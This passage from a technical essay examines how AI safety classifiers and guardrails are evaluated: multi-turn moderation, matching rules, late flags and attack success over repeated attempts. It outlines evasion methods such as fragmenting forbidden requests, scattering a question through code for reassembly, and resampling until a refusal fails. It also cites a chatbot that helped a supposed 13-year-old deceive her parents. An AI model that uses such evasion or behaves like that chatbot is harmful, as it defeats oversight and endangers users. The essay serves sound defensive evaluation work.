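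Some evaluators judge only the end of a conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) gives an assistant five cues that the user is in distress, either close together or spread out, and grades the reply at turn 21. The judge sees only that reply and the message before it. This works well for testing whether the assistant responds to distress once all the cues have appeared. It would be a poor way to look for harmful replies in general, because the assistant's earlier replies are not graded.

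Other classifiers judge the end of a conversation because of how they are built. *LLaVAShield* (2025) explains that Llama Guard 4 assesses only the last speaker in the text it receives. The researchers therefore ran it twice on each conversation, once without the assistant's final message, to judge the user, and once with it, to judge the assistant. For OpenAI's moderation tool, they joined all the assistant's messages into one text and left out the user's, so the two tools read different material from the same conversations. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) adapts Llama Guard 3, which scores individual messages, to judge the latest message in light of the whole conversation. A result labelled "Llama Guard" therefore means little unless the report states what text the classifier received.

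A classifier can also score the whole conversation at once. This lets it connect messages that are far apart, but a single score does not show when the conversation became harmful. To intervene in time, the system has to rescore the conversation after each turn, which can be slow and adds another chance of a false alarm each time. The system in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) recalculates its risk signals over the growing conversation, which took 73 milliseconds per turn for eight-turn conversations and 1,743 milliseconds per turn for 128-turn conversations.

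### Harm that no single output contains

The calculations so far assume that every harmful conversation contains at least one harmful output, but some contain none. In what Mishra and colleagues call a fragmentation attack, the user splits a forbidden request into narrow technical questions. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together the answers make up a prohibited procedure. A user can also collect harmless facts about a person until there are enough to identify or target that person.

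Such a conversation has m = 0, so the formula gives a sensitivity of zero. The conversation also does not affect per-output sensitivity. If the invented example had 20 more conversations of this kind, per-output sensitivity would still be 60%, but per-episode sensitivity would fall from 79.5% to about 66% (79.5 out of 120). In a test set containing only such conversations, per-output sensitivity would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

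Mishra and colleagues define this kind of harm by three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole violates the policy.
2. Every turn, scored without the others, stays below the threshold for a single turn.
3. A score that takes the earlier turns into account crosses the threshold for a conversation.

The second condition depends on the classifier as well as the conversation. A weak classifier could give a low score to an openly harmful answer, and the harm would then seem to come only from accumulation across the conversation. Human labellers need to judge the outputs too, first alone and then in context, to distinguish classifier errors from harm that does accumulate.

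Many outputs turn out to be harmful once the labeller sees the context. Park and colleagues recount a test of Snapchat's chatbot in which a researcher posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a secret trip to meet a 31-year-old man. The chatbot gave advice on planning the trip and lying to her parents. Travel tips are harmless on their own, but these are harmful as a reply to that message. If labellers read each output with the preceding conversation, this one counts as harmful and per-output sensitivity is defined again.

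Copying a conversation's label onto all its outputs produces a misleading detection rate. In the invented example, the 100 harmful conversations contain 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are harmless. The classifier flags 180 of the 300 harmful outputs and about seven of the harmless ones. If the evaluator labels all 1,000 as harmful, measured per-output sensitivity drops from 60% to 18.7%, mostly because harmless outputs that the classifier correctly left unflagged now count as misses. Mishra and colleagues copy labels this way to train their detector, giving later turns more weight, but they measure its performance on whole conversations.

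Conversation-level tests can be misleading when harmful and harmless conversations differ in length. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations, and found that every harmful one had three user messages and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted messages would score perfectly. They therefore generated 1,200 conversations of eight user messages each and matched the harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topics.

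On 240 of these conversations, GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 1.000 when it read the full transcript, while a score based on the highest value at any turn reached 0.553. Reading the whole conversation may explain only part of this gap, because the two methods differ in much more than the amount of text they score. The turn score measures how far the conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, so it already uses some history, and it does not assess harm directly.

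Despite its low overall figure, the drift score reached 0.992 on fragmentation attacks and 1.000 on conversations that gradually wore down the model's refusals. On conversations that collected personal information, it was 0.000, meaning every harmless conversation ranked above every harmful one. This complete reversal probably reflects how the test conversations were generated, so it is weak evidence of how well a good turn-level classifier would do.

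Reading the whole transcript does not guarantee good results either. Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, Qwen3Guard, both scored close to 1.0 on generated conversations. On 972 conversations from existing collections, with attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The harmful and harmless conversations in that set came from different collections, so Qwen3Guard's high score may partly reflect differences in style between them.

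### Reading an output together with its prompt

An exchange classifier can detect a harmful output that looks harmless without its prompt, such as the answer to the riddle about "winter's breath". It also helps against reconstruction attacks. Anthropic's previous guardrail checked prompts and outputs with separate classifiers. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a harmful question through code and telling the model to put them together and answer. The prompt classifier failed to detect the question because it looked like code, and the output classifier checked the answer without the prompt.

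The exchange classifier also checks only the prompt at first. But Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled pieces resemble ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

Red teamers tested both designs, each set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the older system and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read outputs, which raised the cost by about 50%, and the two systems protected different Claude models. The result therefore supports the change in design but does not show how much of the improvement came from reading the prompt and response together.

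An exchange classifier can only use the context it receives. If it receives only the latest message and response, it will be no better at detecting a harmful procedure spread over ten exchanges than a classifier that reads outputs alone.

Leaving out the conversation history can also keep earlier replies from affecting a rating. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used GPT-5-mini to rate each response in simulated conversations with vulnerable users, and withheld the earlier turns because a judge that has seen several bad replies may rate the next one more harshly. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the model handles each message. But the researchers gave the judge a description of the user's situation and the expected outcome. A judge that knows a case ends in suicide may find fault with a reply that would have seemed adequate at the time, so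 withholding the history did not remove every outside influence on the ratings.

### A comparison on real incidents

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested moderation systems on conversations from real incidents. They reviewed more than 700 reports and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot's behaviour could harm the company that deployed it. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. They also made a safe version of each conversation by rewriting only the chatbot's replies.

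They ran ten moderation systems and three general language models on both sets. If a system could handle conversations, they replayed each one turn by turn. Otherwise they submitted the messages separately and counted a harmful conversation as detected if the system flagged any message in it. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | What it can assess | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
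|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | Single messages | 7 (10.3%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Single messages | 8 (11.8%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Single messages | 33 (48.5%) | 1 (1.5%) |
| LangChain evaluator | Single messages | 47 (69.1%) | 8 (11.8%) |
| LLM Guard | Single messages | 52 (76.5%) | 35 (51.5%) |
| ShieldGemma | Last turn | 24 (35.3%) | 12 (17.6%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | Last message | 29 (42.6%) | 12 (17.6%) |
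| Mistral Moderation | Last turn | 29 (42.6%) | 19 (27.9%) |
| Granite Guardian | Last turn | 34 (50.0%) | 17 (25.0%) |
| Lakera | Last turn | 38 (55.9%) | 33 (48.5%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole conversation | 51 (75.0%) | 2 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whole conversation | 60 (88.2%) | 3 (4.4%) |
| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 61 (89.7%) | 5 (7.4%) |

The paper's false-positive rates are different because it divides wrongly flagged conversations by all flagged conversations, which gives one minus precision. For LLM Guard, the paper reports 40.2% (35 of 87 flags), but the system flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations, or 51.5%.

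The general language models did best, and they were the only systems to judge each conversation as a whole. But they were also given RealHarm's own hazard categories, which the researchers had developed from the same incidents, while the other systems mostly applied their own fixed policies. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter for toxic language is unlikely to catch. Among the ten moderation systems, the ability to handle conversations made no consistent difference, since the lowest and highest detection rates both came from systems limited to single messages.

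In the test of single messages, Le Jeune and colleagues checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in harmful conversations, and only the chatbot's in safe ones, because the safe conversations still contained problematic user messages. But those user messages are the same in both versions. A filter that reacted only to them would count as detecting the harmful version and raising no false alarm on the safe one, even if it could not tell the good reply from the bad one.

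With 68 conversations in each set, one conversation moves a rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Some of the conversations may also consist of a single exchange. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. The dataset shows that several widely used filters would have missed most of these incidents, but it can't show how much they would improve if they were given whole conversations. To measure that, an evaluator would have to run the same classifier on the same pairs both message by message and with the full conversation, checking the same speakers' messages in both versions.

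## When a flag counts as a detection

For the single-message filters tested on real incidents, one flag anywhere in a harmful conversation counted as a detection. This is a matching rule, which defines when a flag counts as catching a harm. A stricter rule could have lowered the detection rates without any change to the filters.

From loose to strict, an evaluator can require:

1. any flag in the episode
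2. a flag on a harmful output
3. a flag before the harm reaches the user
4. a flag that names the right category of harm
5. a flag that gets every category right at once

Timing and category are separate demands, and an evaluator can combine them.

Take the 100 harmful conversations of the invented example again, with a per-output sensitivity of 60% and a per-output false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose now that every harmful output breaks two policies, a main one and a lesser one. When the classifier flags a harmful output, it names each of the two correctly 80% of the time and never adds a third. If all errors are independent, the rules give these results:

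| Matching rule | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---:|
| Any flag in the conversation | 81.2% |
| A flag on a harmful output | 79.5% |
| A flag on a harmful output with the main category right | 72.1% |
| A flag on a harmful output with both categories right | 64.8% |
| A flag on the first harmful output | 60.0% |
| A flag on the first harmful output with both categories right | 38.4% |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row. Which row to publish depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag sends the whole conversation to a human reviewer, any flag is enough, even one on a harmless output, because the reviewer will read the rest. If a flag blocks an output, it has to come before the user reads the harmful text. The flag's category also matters when different harms lead to different responses, such as a helpline message for self-harm and a ban for bomb-making.

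The 60% figure assumes that the system checks each output before showing it. If the system also ends the conversation at the first flag, a false alarm on an earlier output prevents the harm too. When harm starts at the fifth output, such false alarms raise the figure to 61.6%.

### Flags that are right by chance

The any-flag rule gives 81.2% rather than 79.5% because harmful conversations also contain harmless outputs, and a false alarm on one of those counts as a detection. The difference is small here because the conversations are short and false alarms are rare. In an agent's run of 100 actions, one of them harmful, the same classifier would flag the harmful action 60% of the time but at least one action 85% of the time.

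The earlier example of a device that flags 10% of outputs at random shows how far this can go.

| Matching rule | Classifier | Random device |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any flag in the conversation | 81.2% | 65.1% |
| A flag on a harmful output | 79.5% | 25.5% |
| A flag on the first harmful output | 60.0% | 10.0% |

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of outputs at random, and a conversation counts as detected if any of its outputs is flagged. The classifier would detect 88% of harmful conversations with 20 outputs and over 99% of those with 50. It would flag harmless conversations of the same length just as often, so any-flag sensitivity is informative only when reported with the share of harmless conversations that contain any flag.

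Even that comparison fails if the harmful conversations are longer than the harmless ones. If harmful conversations had 20 outputs each and harmless ones had five, the random device would flag 88% of the harmful conversations and 41% of the harmless ones, so it would seem to detect harm.

Another check is to compare the classifier with random flagging at the same rate. In the example, the classifier flags 277 of the 10,000 outputs. Flagging the same share at random would detect about 24% of the harmful conversations under the any-flag rule, so chance does not explain most of the classifier's 81% detection rate.

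A loose rule for counting detections has distorted results across the field of time-series anomaly detection, where researchers look for events such as faults in a machine's readings. Their labels mark stretches of time as anomalous, but their detectors flag single points. Under a common procedure called point adjustment, if a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as detected. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores could rival the best published detectors after this adjustment.

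For example, if a detector flags 2% of 10,000 points at random, and those points include ten anomalous stretches of 100 points each, it will hit at least one point in about 87% of the stretches. The adjustment therefore counts about 867 of the 1,000 anomalous points as detected. False alarms are still counted individually, and there are about 180 among the 9,000 normal points. The adjustment thus raises sensitivity from 2% to 87% and precision from 10% to 83%.

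The distortion arises because each correct flag counts for a whole stretch, while each false alarm counts for only a single point. An evaluator would make the same mistake by crediting a classifier with detecting every harmful output in a conversation after it flagged one. In the invented example, this would raise per-output sensitivity from 60% to 92.5% and leave the per-output false-positive rate at 1%.

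Kim and colleagues proposed making the adjustment only if the detector flags more than a set share of the points in a stretch. With a 20% threshold, the random detector in the calculation above would gain almost nothing.

### Several flags for one harm

The classifier in the example flags 180 harmful outputs but detects only about 79.5 harmful conversations. The other 100 or so flags are repeats, in conversations it has already caught. They don't affect sensitivity per conversation, but they can change precision a great deal. There are also 97 false alarms on harmless outputs, and the evaluator has three ways to treat the repeats:

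| Treatment of repeat flags | Precision |
|---|---:|
| Count each as a correct flag | 65% (180 of 277) |
| Ignore them | 45% (79.5 of 176.5) |
| Count each as a false alarm | 29% (79.5 of 277) |

If the evaluator also merges the false alarms within each harmless conversation, precision is 48%, the per-conversation figure given earlier.

Some evaluators count repeats as false alarms, although this looks harsh. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues, 2017) compares scoring methods for programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one example, a program reports a single long seizure as six short ones. "Any-overlap" scoring, which accepts any overlap in time between an alarm and a seizure, counts this as one detection with no false alarms. A method borrowed from keyword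 search in speech recordings counts it as one detection and five false alarms.

Ziyabari and colleagues think the keyword method penalizes a program too heavily for splitting a long seizure. They are also uneasy about any-overlap scoring because it hides repeated alarms, and critical care clinicians say a low false alarm rate matters most to them.

Conversely, one alarm can cover several events. In another of their examples, an alarm starts halfway through the first of three seizures and runs on through the other two. The keyword method gives a sensitivity of 33%, scoring each second separately gives 83%, and any-overlap scoring gives 100%. Similarly, if a flag covers a whole conversation containing three unrelated harms, the evaluator could count one detection or three.

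### How much of the harm a flag covers

Seizure detection research has a loose matching rule called any-overlap scoring. It gives full credit to a program that marks only one second of a ten-second seizure, and also to one that marks the whole seizure plus nine extra seconds. Ziyabari and colleagues instead propose time-aligned scoring, which gives credit for the share of the seizure that the program marked, so marking five seconds of a ten-second seizure earns half a detection.

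They measured the effect on five programs, using recordings of 614 seizures from 50 patients. Each program's name abbreviates the methods it combines.

| Program | Any overlap | Time-aligned | Each moment scored separately |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HMM/SdA | 35.4% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| HMM/LSTM | 30.1% | 22.8% | 50.5% |
| IPCA/LSTM | 33.0% | 22.1% | 51.0% |
| CNN/MLP | 39.1% | 31.6% | 65.0% |
| CNN/LSTM | 30.8% | 12.5% | 9.8% |

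Time-aligned scoring lowers all five sensitivities, but by different amounts. HMM/SdA loses half its sensitivity and drops from second place to fourth. A loose rule can therefore make every detector look better and change which one looks best.

Scoring each moment separately raises three of the five sensitivities above their any-overlap values. A long seizure contains more moments than a short one, so it counts for more, and these programs tend to catch the longer seizures. Similarly, per-output sensitivity counts a conversation with five harmful outputs five times. Scoring by the moment also multiplies the false alarms, from 77 to 6,738 per 24 hours for CNN/MLP.

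Ziyabari and colleagues rate CNN/LSTM highest, which a reader could not tell from any of these sensitivities. They prefer it mainly because it raises only seven false alarms per 24 hours under any-overlap scoring, while the other programs raise between 60 and 77.

Besides giving full credit for any overlap or partial credit by duration, evaluators can require a minimum overlap. *Avoiding Post-processing with Event-Based Detection in Biomedical Signals* (Seeuws, De Vos and Bertrand, 2022) uses intersection over union, a measure from computer vision that divides the time the alarm and the event share by the total time that either covers. An alarm covering four seconds of a ten-second seizure, and nothing else, scores 0.4, which counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.25 but a miss at 0.5. As the threshold approaches zero, this becomes any-overlap scoring. For real recordings, the paper sets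 the threshold at 0.5 and also reports the share of alarms that overlap an event but score below 0.5, so readers can tell near misses from false alarms.

A later proposal keeps the any-overlap rule but fixes its details. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, recommend that evaluators:

- count any overlap between an alarm and a seizure, however short
- accept alarms from 30 seconds before the marked start of the seizure to 60 seconds after its marked end
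- merge events less than 90 seconds apart
- split events longer than five minutes

The tolerance allows for uncertainty in the labels, because experts often disagree about when a seizure starts and ends. An early alarm may also help the patient. Dan and colleagues admit that their parameters are somewhat arbitrary and that users may need to adapt them. They ask researchers to publish a second-by-second score alongside the event score. Clinicians can use the event score to see how many seizures the program missed, while the second-by-second score shows how closely the program's marks match the expert's.

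Evaluators of text classifiers could adopt much of this. Labellers may disagree about which output in a conversation was the first harmful one, so it can be reasonable to credit a flag on the output just before the labelled one, if the report says so. An agent's run can last for hours, and a rule for when to merge or split harmful events would determine how many to count.

Text differs from seizures in other ways. Duration is a fair measure of how much of a seizure a program caught, but one sentence in a long answer may contain all of the harm. A nurse can still respond to an alarm that sounds a minute late, but a late flag cannot take back what a user has read. Attackers can also reword their prompts to delay the flag. Finally, a seizure continues whether or not the alarm sounds, but a blocking classifier stops the model from writing the rest of the answer, which complicates any test on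 complete answers.

### Flags that come too late

Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges saved from human red teaming. They graded the model's whole completion for harm, but counted the attack as defended if the classifier flagged anything while the model was writing. They note in a footnote that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

Suppose the model writes a harmful eight-step procedure and the classifier flags it at step eight. The attack counts as a failure because it was flagged, even though the user has already read seven steps. The best probe in this comparison let through about 1.4% of attacks, a rate that counts every late flag as a successful defence.

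A flag also cuts off the rest of the response, which makes the rule less generous than it seems. If the flag comes at step one, the user never sees the other seven steps, so it is reasonable to call the attack a failure. A flag on a harmless opening sentence prevents the harm just as well, although it would not count under a rule that requires a flag on harmful text. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on how often flags arrive after the user has seen the harmful text.

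Sharma and colleagues had checked this for an earlier system, in an appendix to the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper. That system blocked 96.70% of 10,000 complete outputs sampled from jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier had blocked an output, they cut the text at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with an answer from a model without safeguards. It judged 117 of the shortened outputs to be harmful, and they concluded that the system blocked too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

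That percentage is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the input classifier stopped before the user could see any answer. It would be higher as a share of the output classifier's own blocks. For example, if the output classifier had made 2,000 of the blocks, about 6% of those would have come too late.

Counting the late blocks as misses lowers the block rate only from 96.70% to 95.53%, but it raises the number of unblocked attempts by about a third, from 330 to 447. The number of harmful answers that reach a user could rise by an even larger proportion, because some of the 330 unblocked outputs may have been harmless. For this system, the any-flag rule hardly changes the detection rate but could noticeably understate how often attacks succeed.

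Cutting a saved output at the flag also assumes that the live system stops there. In the red-teaming programme for an earlier prototype, a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error. A test on saved outputs would have counted those attacks as blocked. It is safest to grade the text that the user received.

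The timing of a flag also depends on how developers train the classifier. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, at every token, whether the finished output will be harmful, which rewards early warnings. When training their probe, Cunningham and colleagues give almost no weight to the parts of a harmful exchange that it scores as harmless, so it can give an innocent opening a low score with little penalty. This should reduce false alarms but may delay the flag.

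In the invented example, the amount of harm that gets through depends on what the system does after a flag. Ignoring false alarms, the 300 harmful outputs fare as follows:

| What the system does | Harmful outputs that reach the user |
|---|---:|
| Blocks the flagged output and ends the conversation | about 53 |
| Blocks the flagged output and lets the conversation continue | 120 |
| Checks each output after showing it and ends the conversation at a flag | about 132 |

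In the first two cases, 60 of the 100 harmful conversations have a flag on their first harmful output, so a rule based on the first harmful output gives both systems the same detection rate. But the system that ends the conversation lets through fewer than half as many harmful outputs as the other.

### Scoring the time of the first flag

A guard that checks an answer as the model writes it can also be scored on how early it flags harm. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that reads the model's internal activations and is designed to flag harmful text just before it appears. One component is trained to recognise positions where harm will begin within a fixed number of tokens. A flag at such a position is ideal for blocking, but a rule that requires the flag to fall on harmful text would not count it as a detection.

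The paper uses two timing measures. One is the share of answers a guard flags within the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens. The other is the average number of answer tokens the user never sees because the guard flagged the answer first. The test below used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream is designed to check text token by token. WildGuard and ShieldGemma normally judge finished text, so the researchers ran them repeatedly on the growing answer.

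| Guard | Flagged within 8 tokens | Flagged within 64 tokens | Average tokens withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AERIC | 57.5% | 64.4% | 32.5 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 14.4% | 7.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.1% | 21.9% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.7% | 10.6% | 4.3 |

ShieldGemma flags more answers within 64 tokens than WildGuard does, so a detection rate that ignores timing would rank it higher. But WildGuard withholds slightly more text, because nearly all of its flags come in the first eight tokens.

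The table is weaker evidence that AERIC beats the other guards. The test counts flags on answers to harmful requests without first establishing which answers were harmful, so these percentages are not sensitivities. If Qwen3-8B refused a request, any flag on the refusal was a false alarm. AERIC's score also takes the request into account, and eight tokens are only a few words, so many of its early flags may be due to the request rather than the answer.

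The results for Qwen3Guard-Stream also depend heavily on which model writes the answers. When a Gemma model answered the same requests, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 32.8% within 64 tokens, about three times as many as before, while AERIC's rate dropped to 46.6%. Different refusal rates could explain part of the change.

The thresholds are not comparable either. The researchers set AERIC's threshold to flag as many harmful answers as possible while flagging at most 10% of safe ones in a separate calibration set. They left the other guards on their built-in decision rules, which may flag answers far less readily. A 10% limit is very loose for a system that interrupts answers, compared with the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic set for its classifiers.

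The gap is much smaller when the comparison doesn't depend on a threshold. On two other test sets with labelled safe and harmful responses, AERIC reached an AUROC of 0.714 and 0.858 with Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3Guard-Stream reached 0.683 and 0.822. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These results use the monitor's score at the end of the response, so they don't measure how early it flags harm. A fair test of timing would set every guard to the same false-positive rate, count only responses that a judge had found harmful, and measure the flag's position from where the harm began.

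### Getting the category right

Under the rules described so far, a flag only had to mark something as harmful. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) applies the strictest category rule. The two models read a policy supplied by the developer and decide whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's internal test gave them several policies at once and counted a text as correctly classified only if the model's decisions matched the reference labels for every policy.

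| Model | Texts with every policy right |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A score of 46.3% does not mean that the larger safeguard model misses more than half of all harmful content. A text fails if the model gets nine policies right and one wrong, and the error can be a false alarm as easily as a miss. The report does not say how many policies each test included, which makes a large difference to how the score should be read. If errors on different policies were independent and equally common, 46.3% would correspond to the following accuracy on a single policy:

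| Policies judged at once | Accuracy on each policy |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 20 | 96.2% |

The score also depends on how many of the texts break no policy. A model that always answered "no violation" would get all of those right and the others wrong.

The same report gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for the larger safeguard model on two public test sets. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number. The gap between these scores and 46.3% can't be attributed to the matching rule, because the texts, policies and measure all differ. To isolate the rule's effect, OpenAI would have to score the same decisions on the same texts both ways.

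Exact matching is a sensible standard for a system that has to report which policies a text broke. It is too strict for a system that blocks any harmful text, because confusing two categories of harm would not change what the user sees. A developer could judge a system for either use from its sensitivity and false-positive rate for each policy.

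## Attack success per attempt and per goal

A guardrail that lets through 1% of attacks may still let through almost everyone who can try several hundred times. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the report states how many attempts the attacker had at each goal.

One-shot ASR gives each goal a single attempt and reports the share of goals achieved. Top-1 of K gives each goal K attempts and counts the goal as achieved if at least one succeeds. One minus Top-1 of K is the share of goals for which the system withstood all K attempts. OpenAI's defender success rate for GPT-6 Astra is a rate of this kind.

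For a single goal, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the same formula applies as for a conversation with several harmful outputs, except that the extra chances now help the attacker:

Top-1 of K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Researchers also use "Top-1" in another sense. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the paper introducing the jailbreak method GPTFuzzer calculates each prompt template's success rate over all goals, then reports the highest. Suppose three templates each work on four of ten goals, and eight of the goals have at least one template that works. The best template has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries all three achieves 80% of the goals. The 40% figure better indicates how much damage one template could do if it spread online. It will be too high, though, if the researchers chose the template on the same goals they used to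 score it.

### Estimating the rate from recorded attempts

An evaluator could make exactly K attempts at each goal and record whether any succeeded, but the result is noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a better method, designed to estimate how often at least one of K generated programs passes its tests. Applied to attacks, it requires n recorded attempts at a goal, where n is at least K. If c of them succeeded, the estimate is:

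Top-1 of K = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to pick K of the n recorded attempts, and C(n − c, K) is the number of those picks that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two successes and K = 5, there are 252 possible picks, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut consistently gives results that are too low, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times K. The shortcut in effect draws attempts from the record with replacement, so it can count the same failure several times.

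The evaluator has to apply the estimator to each goal separately and then average the results. If four of ten attempts succeed on one goal and none of ten succeed on another, the estimates for K = 5 are 97.6% and 0%, which average 48.8%. Pooling the attempts, for four successes in 20, would give 71.8%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt and n is reasonably large compared with K. It criticises evaluators of code-writing agents who set n to the number of test cases run on a single program. A red team would make a similar mistake if it treated ten messages in one conversation as ten independent attempts.

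An attacker who rewrites the prompt after every refusal also breaks the independence assumption, because later attempts build on earlier ones. In that case, the evaluator can run the attacker's whole procedure several times from the beginning and treat each run as one attempt.

### Why an average cannot be converted

The formula for a single goal does not work on the one-shot ASR of a whole test set, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. The three systems below all have a one-shot ASR of 1% over 100 goals.

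| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 10% for ten goals, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% for one goal, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given one-shot ASR, Top-1 of K is highest when every goal is equally easy. It is lowest when attempts at each goal either always succeed or always fail, because further attempts then add nothing. A reader who knows only the one-shot ASR cannot tell which case applies.

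The spread across goals can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method called ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot ASR than randomly changing letters and capitalisation. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher ASR. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of the goals, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

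At large K, the result depends mostly on the hardest goals, because the attacker has already achieved the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on several models. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average success rate across prompts usually approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law, because a small number of prompts had very low chances of success. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no very hard prompts slowed the average.

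Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of goals still standing by the same factor. Feng and colleagues use this to predict the success rate after N attempts from a smaller number, n:

ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The more goals there are with a very low chance of success, the smaller the exponent α is and the more slowly the success rate rises. If an attack achieves 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 80% after 1,000 attempts, because making ten times as many attempts halves the share of goals not yet achieved, from 40% to about 20%.

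Feng and colleagues tested such predictions on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. Putting each goal's observed success rate into the single-goal formula gave an average error of 12.0 points. That method treats a goal with no success in 100 attempts as having no chance of success, although its true chance might be one in 500. The estimator based on C(n, K) cannot make these predictions because it needs at least 1,000 recorded attempts per goal to estimate the rate after 1,000.

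These predictions depend on the chances of success following a beta distribution. Feng and colleagues also warn that a fitted α applies only to the goals, attack, model and judge used to measure it. A developer who changes any of these has to measure α again.

### The best of 392 responses against one response

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that was invalid because the two success rates were based on different numbers of attempts. The paper introducing Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 for the method on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an existing method, GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

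For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 model configurations, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. For GCG, the judge saw one response per goal. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time. GCG may be the weaker method, but these figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the researchers would try each goal with 392 of the 500 prompt suffixes that GCG produces as it runs.

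They then tested whether the configurations themselves made the model easier to attack. Using two Llama 2 models and the original 100 prompts, they sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 configurations. One-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's word choice more random). But top-1 of 49 rose with temperature.

At higher temperatures, attacks on many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more prompts went from almost no chance of a successful attack to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the average success rate for a single attempt, but not over 49 attempts, because an attack with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

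Repeating a plain request can achieve a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160-prompt benchmark whose test prompts they had criticised and sent each prompt, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. At a temperature of 2.0, Top-1 of 50 was 0.83. The benchmark's developers had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and below 0.6 for most of the others. But their baseline was one plain attempt per prompt, which succeeded 31% of the time.

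The 0.83 does not exactly match the published figures because the judges differed. It may also overstate harm, since many of the prompts were not clearly harmful. Top-1 of K also gives the judge K chances to accept a failed response by mistake, so a false positive becomes more likely as K increases.

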